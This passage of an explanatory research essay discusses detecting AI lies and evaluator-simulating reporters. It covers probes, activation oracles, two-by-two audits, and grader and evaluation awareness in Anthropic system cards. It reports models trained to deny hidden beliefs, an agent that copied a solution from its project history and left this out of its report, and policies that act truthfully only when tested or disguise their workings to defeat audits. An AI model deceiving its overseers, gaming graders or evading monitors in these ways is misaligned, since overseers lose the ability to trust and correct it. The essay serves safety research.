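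They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief while their answers deny it. One had learned that its user was female. When it translated a sentence into French, it reasoned that it needed feminine endings and used them. When the user asked whether it thought she was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, then said it had no information. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, models of this kind acted on the belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with another, so they had learned more than fixed replies.

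The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. This suggests that its scores still carried some information about which answers were lies, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer suited these models. The second probe did well on models that had only been told to keep the user's gender secret, so training probably caused its decline. The other two detectors were near chance even on those models, so they may be poor at recognising this kind of lie.

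An AI judge that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured the judge. Such selection is hard to avoid, because researchers need some way of detecting a model's belief to prove that it is lying. Their tests therefore leave out any lie that no current method can establish.

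A balanced accuracy of 0.65 isn't enough to judge an individual answer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are lies, and a detector catches 65% of the lies but also flags 35% of the honest answers. It flags about 353 answers, of which six or seven are lies, so a flag raises the probability of a lie from 1% to about 2%. An auditor could learn more from several flags on related questions. Cooney and colleagues think detectors may be useful as one tool among many.

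Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four lie detectors tended to do better on more capable models. These models were instructed to lie, and nobody knows whether the result extends to lies learned in training.

### Activation oracles and other ways of asking

A probe answers one question, and a developer has to train another for each new question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about a set of activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder words, and the researchers add the other model's activations at the placeholders. If a is the oracle's own activation vector at a placeholder and v is the vector to insert, the new vector is

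a + |a| × v / |v|

where |a| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. If |a| is 50 and |v| is 8, v is stretched to a length of 50 before being added, so activations from different sources have comparable effects.

The oracles learned from about a million examples. These included questions about another model's instructions, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and requests for the words just before or after the text that had produced the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles to models trained to keep secrets, although none of the activations in the oracles' training data came from such models.

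One group of secret-keeping models gave hints about a word without ever saying it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that both ordinary prompting and activation-reading tools could uncover the word in a model of this type. In the later tests, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading tool. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Ordinary prompting, such as asking the model to complete "The secret is", still worked better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

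Oracles also recovered some facts that a model had learned in training but that its prompt didn't mention, such as an invented person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express uncertainty, because they never learned to. A confident "Yes, the diamond is there" from an oracle would therefore be weak evidence.

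*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona within the same model to reveal what the main persona conceals. This persona has access to the model's internal states. Like an activation oracle, it is a trained reporter, so it too could learn to simulate an evaluator.

### Truth or the evaluator's belief

A probe trained on an evaluator's labels is ambiguous in the same way as the SmartVault's reporter. If the labels are all correct, a direction that represents the truth and one that represents the evaluator's belief fit them equally well. Which direction the probe learns may depend only on which is larger.

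Suppose one activation is +1 when the diamond is there and −1 when it isn't, and another is +3 when the evaluator thinks it is there and −3 otherwise. On clean training data the two always have the same sign. A common way to build a probe is to subtract the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. Here that gives weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so the truth contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the score and the evaluator's belief contributes 3 × 3 = 9. In the transistor theft these become −1 and +9, so the probe classifies the diamond as safe. If the sizes of the activations were swapped, the probe would detect the theft.

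To find out which kind of probe they have, developers need test cases in which the truth, the evaluator's belief and the model's answer do not all match. Two kinds of theft are enough, one that the evaluator notices and one that the evaluator misses, as long as the model answers that the diamond is safe in both.

| What the probe reads | Theft the evaluator can't see | Theft the evaluator can see |
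|---|---|---|
| The truth | Stolen | Stolen |
| The evaluator's belief | Safe | Stolen |
| The model's answer | Safe | Safe |

The test also needs cases where the diamond is safe, since a probe that always reported a theft would otherwise pass. Most of the experiments with dishonest models resemble the right-hand column, because the models deny something that a well-informed person knows. A probe that reads such a person's beliefs would therefore pass. The fake positives in the measurement-tampering tasks resemble the middle column, and the probes had more trouble with them.

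Someone has to know about the theft in the middle column to grade the test. An operator can stage that theft and fool an onlooker. A probe that passes isn't reading the onlooker's belief, but it might be reading the operator's. Nobody can stage the transistor theft, so the developer has to assume that a direction that gave the right answer for every known trick will also give it for unknown ones.

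### What would count as a belief

It is also unclear what a probe would have to find to show that the model believes the diamond is gone. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that research on belief in language models lacks an agreed account of what belief is. Philosophers and economists often infer a person's beliefs from bets and choices, but a language model can't collect winnings and may have no stable preferences. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs, since tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. They also accept that models may turn out to have nothing that should be called a belief.

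They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

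Accuracy is not enough, because it can only be tested on questions with settled answers, and on those questions the truth coincides with other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe or being easy to verify online. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences with "not", even if its training data included some other negated sentences. The experiments with Contrast-Consistent Search showed that coherence has the same weakness. There is also some evidence against uniformity, since the direction that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between positive and negative sentences.

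Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing that representation and checking whether the model's output changes. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation.

An evaluator simulator complicates this test. It bases its answers on the model's record of what the evaluator believes, so changing that record would change its answers about the diamond. Testing the model's other predictions would reveal more. Changing its record of the diamond should alter its prediction of what a jeweller would find on opening the vault, while changing its record of the evaluator's belief should alter its prediction of what the evaluator would write in the log. This works only if the model makes such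 predictions and researchers can change one record without disturbing the other.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with true beliefs and moving on to systematically false ones once the methods are reliable. For a developer worried about simulators, the second step is the difficult one, because the developer can learn something new from a probe only when the model's belief differs from the evaluator's.

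### Which policies a probe can expose

A probe that isn't used in training doesn't make any of the six policies less likely. It can expose the plain, best-inference and assisted-evaluator simulators if the system still computes the diamond's location and stores it in a form the probe can read. The SmartVault's predictor probably computes the location, but a simple probe may not be able to read it if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones.

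A probe could be especially useful against a switching policy, because it can reveal the questions on which the policy stops translating. But in the example of the rigged camera, the reporter answers without ever establishing whether the thief takes the diamond, so the probe would have to read the predictor's later activations.

Neither a check-passing simulator nor an approval-seeking policy gets rewarded for satisfying a probe that doesn't affect training. If developers train a model against the probe, the probe's results become weaker evidence, because the model can learn to hide the truth from the probe instead of reporting it.

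## Auditing for an internal model of the evaluator

An auditor can look for the network's record of what the evaluator believes, which a simulator uses to produce its answers. A truth probe, by contrast, is meant to detect information that the simulator leaves out of its answers. If a reporter's answers about the diamond change when the auditor alters the record of the evaluator's beliefs, but not when the auditor alters the record of where the diamond is, the reporter is probably simulating the evaluator.

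### Representation, influence and substitution

An audit of this kind can support three claims, which get harder to establish from top to bottom:

- Representation: the network contains information about what its evaluator believes.
- Influence: this information affects the model's answers.
- Substitution: this information settles the answer where the truth ought to settle it.

Finding a representation of the evaluator inside a model shows little by itself. Novels, news reports and online arguments are full of people who are mistaken or deceived, and a model that predicts such text well has to keep track of what they believe. Even the direct translator has to model the evaluator's concepts.

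An honest model's answers can also depend on its model of the evaluator. A translator might tell a jeweller that somebody has tampered with the camera, and tell an engineer which memory accesses disabled it. If an auditor suppressed the translator's record of what its listener understands, the wording of its answers would change, but it should still say that the diamond is gone. A simulator differs from a translator only because it reports what the evaluator would believe in place of the truth. To test for this, an auditor has to vary the truth and the evaluator's belief separately.

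### A two-by-two audit

The auditor first builds equal numbers of four kinds of case. In the first, nothing goes wrong, and the evaluator correctly believes the diamond is on its pedestal. In the second, a lamp fails, and the evaluator mistakes the dark pedestal for an empty one although the diamond is still there. In the third, a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera to play a looped video, so the evaluator believes the diamond is still there. In the fourth, a thief takes the diamond clumsily, and the evaluator knows it is gone.

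The next step is to find directions in the network's activations that track the belief and the truth. Let a(+, −) be the average activations when the diamond is there and the evaluator thinks it is gone, and so on, with the truth first and the belief second. Then

belief direction = ½[a(+, +) + a(−, +)] − ½[a(+, −) + a(−, −)]

truth direction = ½[a(+, +) + a(+, −)] − ½[a(−, +) + a(−, −)]

Suppose the network adds a vector u to its activations when the diamond is there and subtracts it otherwise. Suppose it also adds a vector v when the evaluator believes the diamond is there and subtracts it otherwise. The truth direction is then 2u and the belief direction is 2v, because the other vector cancels in each case. An auditor who compared only quiet nights with clumsy thefts would get 2u + 2v, which mixes the two.

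In all four kinds of case, the evaluator believes what the video seems to show, so the "belief" direction might only track how the video looks. The auditor can check this with two evaluators who watch the same looped video, such as the engineer, who recognises the loop, and a jeweller, who doesn't. If the direction tracks belief, the model's activation along it should differ between the two.

The auditor then changes the activations h along a unit vector d. Subtracting (h · d)d suppresses the feature, and adding a multiple of d strengthens or reverses it. As a control, the auditor makes equally large changes along random directions, since any large enough change may alter a model's answers. While changing one record, the auditor must hold the other fixed. Otherwise, removing the diamond from the predictor's state would also remove it from the predicted video, and even a simulator would change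 its answer.

The table gives the expected answers to "Is the diamond on its pedestal?" The switching policy here translates unless somebody has rigged the camera, in which case it simulates the evaluator.

| Case or change | Translator | Simulator | Switching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed lamp | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rigged camera | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | No | No | No |
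| Kinds of case where reversing the belief record changes the answer | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Kinds of case where reversing the truth record changes the answer | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The auditor already knows the truth in these cases, so the first four rows would reveal the simulator without access to the network. The changes to the activations help explain the wrong answers. If the reporter answers "Yes" about a rigged camera, it may be simulating the evaluator, or the predictor may have failed to detect the theft. Reversing the belief record changes the answer only if the reporter relies on that record.

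An average over all test cases can hide a switching policy. If only one test case in 100 involved a rigged camera, reversing the belief record would change 1% of the answers, which an auditor might dismiss as noise. The auditor therefore has to look at each kind of case separately.

The procedure also assumes that a reporter processes altered activations the same way as ordinary ones. The Alignment Research Center's reply to Demski's proposal describes a reporter that instead interprets an alteration as an instruction to pretend. Such a reporter could respond to a change in the truth record just as a translator would, then go back to simulating the evaluator after the audit.

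### Models already track other people's beliefs

Psychologists use a similar design, the false-belief task, to study people. As *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes, participants predict what a character will do based on a belief that the participants know is false. In one version, someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out, so he still thinks it is in the blue one.

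*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers trained linear probes on the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The results suggest that the models represent a character's belief separately from what an all-knowing reader would believe. Steering the models by adding a chosen direction to their activations changed how well they did on tasks about other people's minds.

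This result is evidence of representation in models far weaker than current ones. It is also evidence of influence, but that influence is harmless, because a model should use its record of Maxi's belief when answering a question about what Maxi thinks. If altering that record had also changed the model's answer about where the chocolate really is, the experiment would have suggested substitution.

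The review also reports that the representation of the all-knowing view is fairly stable, but the representation of a character's belief shifts with irrelevant changes to the prompt. A belief direction that works on one set of questions may therefore fail to detect the belief on another, which would lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that the belief has no influence.

### Recognising a test and predicting the tester

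Much recent research concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This differs from predicting what the tester will conclude. A translator may recognise every test and still answer truthfully, and a plain simulator can copy its evaluator everywhere without ever distinguishing tests from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness matters most in an approval-seeking policy, which could use it to decide when to be accurate.

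Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters internally recognize evaluations. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator, and they took the average difference in activations as their probe. They then used the probe to distinguish honesty-test questions from ordinary chatbot conversations. At the best layer of every model, its AUROC was above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

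The models rarely said they were being tested. Another language model scored their replies to 1,000 questions from the honesty test for stated awareness, and gave at least 93.9% of each model's replies a zero. The probe poorly predicted which questions would prompt a model to mention being tested. Its correlation with stated awareness never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

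Yet when Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the test side of the probe, three of them mentioned testing more. Their average scores rose by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while the results for the fourth were irregular. This shows that the direction can influence what a model says, but not that the model normally uses it, since strengthening a representation of tests may simply bring up the subject.

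The AUROC figures may also partly reflect differences in topic, style and length between the test questions and the conversations. The matched pairs make it unlikely that the probe was built on differences of style, but some of these differences may still happen to lie along the probe's direction. Heidari and colleagues list them among the study's limitations.

Two of the models, Olmo 7B and 32B, could also be examined at earlier stages of training. The distinction between tests and ordinary use was already present in them before any training as an assistant. Training on example replies sharpened it, and later stages barely changed its direction. Much of what a model needs to recognise a test therefore comes from predicting text, as does its knowledge of people's beliefs.

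A model can recognise a test and predict the tester in the same episode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a case in which the model found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, due to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, the model recognised the test, calling the situation "a classic agentic safety test". It then tried to predict what the test would count as correct, and decided to raise the alarm without intervening itself.

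Even whether a model recognises a test is hard to measure. Anthropic compared probes, written descriptions of activations and the model's own rating when asked afterwards, and found that the three agreed only weakly. Simulated scenarios built from real coding sessions scored about as realistic as actual sessions on the probes, but markedly more test-like on the other two measures. When the company suppressed representations linked to evaluation awareness, several kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Recognising a test had therefore probably made the model look slightly better behaved than it was, although the suppressed representations may also have carried other information.

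### Checks for reasoning about graders

Anthropic has also looked for what it calls grader awareness, which is closer to an evaluator simulator. The term covers any sign that a model in training is considering how a grader will score its work. The company examined a version of Mythos 5 on coding tasks from its training. That version differed in important ways from the released one.

The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models trained together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. The researchers took 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from the audited model's text in each task and had the tool describe the activations at each. A Claude model judged whether any description referred to a grader, then used the context to classify the cases as nominal, where the audited model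 merely registered that a grader existed, or exploitative, where it considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

Most cases were nominal, and almost none were visible in the model's text. Almost all exploitative cases occurred in tasks that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for grader exploitation. Both kinds became more common in those tasks during training.

These descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers checked them with a simpler method. They compared the activations after "The Assistant is writing code:" with those after longer versions that mentioned training, grading or a judge to exploit. The resulting directions matched the activations more closely in tasks where the descriptions had indicated awareness of a grader.

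A third method, sparse autoencoders, gave no measure of grader awareness. These autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic suggests that the relevant features may be missing or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate. If the other two methods are right, an auditor using only sparse autoencoders would have missed this model's grader awareness.

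To test whether grader awareness influenced the model's behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from it. As a control, they steered with an unrelated direction (a train arriving at or leaving a station). When steered away from grader awareness, the model less often flagged minor decisions to users as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when the direction specifically described exploiting a judge. The substance of its solutions seemed to change little, though Anthropic didn't measure this.

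Two different methods agree, which is fairly good evidence that the model represents the grader's verdict, and the steering supports the claim that this representation influences its behavior. But nobody tested whether the model substitutes the grader's verdict for the truth. Flagging a minor decision as a judgement call doesn't settle this, because it may please a grader without being false. The two-by-two design would suit this question well. Researchers could collect correct and faulty programs, some of which the grader would misjudge, and ask the model whether each one works. If suppressing the representation of the grader's verdict made the model admit more of the faults that the grader would miss, that would show the model had been using the verdict in place of the truth.

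One training transcript comes closer to showing an internal model of the evaluator. A coding agent found the finished solution in its project's history and used it, but didn't mention this in its final report. In its visible reasoning, the agent presented one choice as ordinary engineering, while the tool described a need to make the reasoning look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports a similar case, in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its activations indicated thoughts of avoiding detection. These are useful leads for an auditor, but Anthropic warns that such descriptions establish only that the model associated its situation with certain ideas.

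The methods may also miss the same problems. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about another Anthropic model, objects that the evaluators were mostly from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That concern applies here because Claude models both described the activations and judged the descriptions.

Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts from its staff's everyday use of the model, which suggests that some habits learned for the grader may not carry over to real use. But when the researchers edited training tasks to resemble real use, the habits became much less common while grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the tasks must therefore also encourage these habits.

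The later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measured how often the model voiced awareness of a grader. A Claude model flagged training episodes that discussed a grader the prompt hadn't mentioned. It flagged most of the longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed roughly constant. The rate was about 5% in training tasks meant to teach good conduct. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying in those tasks because it could undermine oversight, though the company doesn't think most of the flagged episodes involved gaming a grader.

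### Searching without a hypothesis

Anthropic's researchers knew what they were looking for, but an auditor often has to discover that a model has learned to please its evaluator, and which of the evaluator's weaknesses it exploits. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well auditors do this, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours trained into them in one of four ways. An AI investigator questions a model over several turns, with tools such as those for reading activations, and then names the behaviour it suspects. Repeating the investigation with different tools shows how much each one helps.

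A tool may bring up accurate hypotheses that the investigator fails to use well, which *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. Developers therefore can't judge an audit by its tools alone. For example, a description of activations might mention a grader in three of 50 places, and the investigator might still attribute the model's behaviour to ordinary caution. Researchers can measure such failures with planted behaviours because they know the right answer, but behaviours that arise on their own may be harder or easier to find.

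### Simulators in disguise

If an auditor can recognise a model of the evaluator, a developer might penalise reporters that contain one. Several entrants in the 2022 contest proposed this. One approach trains a second network to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalises the reporter if the activations improve the predictions. Another measures how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well. A third looks for structural similarities between the reporter and a network known to predict people.

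An honest reporter gives the same answers as people wherever people are right, so these tests need a kind of prediction that honesty alone doesn't provide. For example, the second network could predict what people say when they are unsure, or how unsure they say they are.

An entry called "mind-blindness" trains a separate human simulator and an adversary, a detector that learns to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's. It trains the reporter to answer correctly while making the detector fail. The entrant argued that a reporter can easily keep what it knows out of its answers, but that running a simulation without leaving any trace in its activations would be much harder.

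The Alignment Research Center's counterexample to this family of proposals is a simulator with deliberately scrambled workings. It gives the same answers as an unscrambled simulator, but its activations don't help predict people in any other way. Cryptographers study an extreme version called indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that almost nothing can be done with it except run it. Many researchers think this is possible, but the proposals would fail against much weaker scrambling. Unscrambling the reporter only has to be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, because the second network then gains nothing from the reporter's activations.

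The disguise takes extra bits and computation, but the simulator may still be simpler than the translator. In the earlier illustration with a large predictor, the translator took 10 million bits and the simulator 1 million. If the disguise took another 2 million, the disguised simulator would still be 7 million bits shorter than the translator. Two entrants suggested strengthening the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, so that it also covers any reporter a developer could easily convert into one that does. The same trick defeats this version, because scrambling can make the conversion hard.

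This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a disguise. Scrambling makes a simulator longer and has no benefit unless there is a penalty to avoid, so training without the penalty should favour the plain version. An auditor can therefore learn more from a model that was never trained against the audit. Anthropic reports that it never used its probes' scores directly as a training signal for Mythos 5, although it sometimes fixed problems in training that the probes had revealed. Such fixes put some pressure on a model to evade the probes, but far less than a penalty at every step would.

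### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that misses some simulators can still help a developer choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 100 reporters, of which 20 are translators, 70 are simulators with a readable model of the evaluator, and 10 are simulators that the audit can't read. If the audit rejects those 70 simulators and no translators, 30 reporters pass. Choosing at random from those 30 instead of all 100 raises the chance of getting a translator from 20% to about 67%, but a third of the reporters that pass are still simulators.

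If the developer penalised readable models of the evaluator during training, and this made 50 of the 70 readable simulators unreadable, 80 reporters would pass, but only a quarter of them would be translators. Every reporter that failed would still be a simulator, so failing would be as informative as before, but passing would be much weaker evidence that a reporter is a translator.

Nobody knows the real proportions. An audit may also fail to read a simulator that isn't disguising itself, for instance because the simulator spreads its model of the evaluator across many layers, or because the auditor's belief direction works only for certain prompts. A developer can test for some of these failures by training simulators on purpose and measuring how many the audit catches, though a simulator that arises by accident may work differently.

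### Which policies an audit can catch

The plain simulator is the easiest to catch, because an auditor can stage cases that the actual evaluator gets wrong. The best-inference simulator often answers those cases correctly, so a direction that tracks the actual evaluator's belief would have little effect on its answers. To expose the best-inference simulator, the auditor needs cases that depend on a concept the evaluator lacks, and a direction that tracks what an ideal reasoner without that concept would conclude.

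To detect an assisted-evaluator simulator, the auditor must know something that the evaluator didn't learn even with AI help. A developer could arrange this by keeping one kind of tampering secret from everyone involved in training. But nobody can stage the undiscovered transistor theft, so an audit has the same limitation in that case as a truth probe.

Signs of grader awareness suggest that an audit may detect a model that simulates the evaluator and passes the checks, because the model may represent the checks as well as the evaluator. If the audit is one of the checks used in training, however, the model can learn to pass it too. If a policy simulates the evaluator only in some cases, the audit must include those cases to detect it. An approval-seeking policy might recognise the audit as a test and answer truthfully until it is over, so the auditor would also need to examine the model's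 activations during ordinary use.
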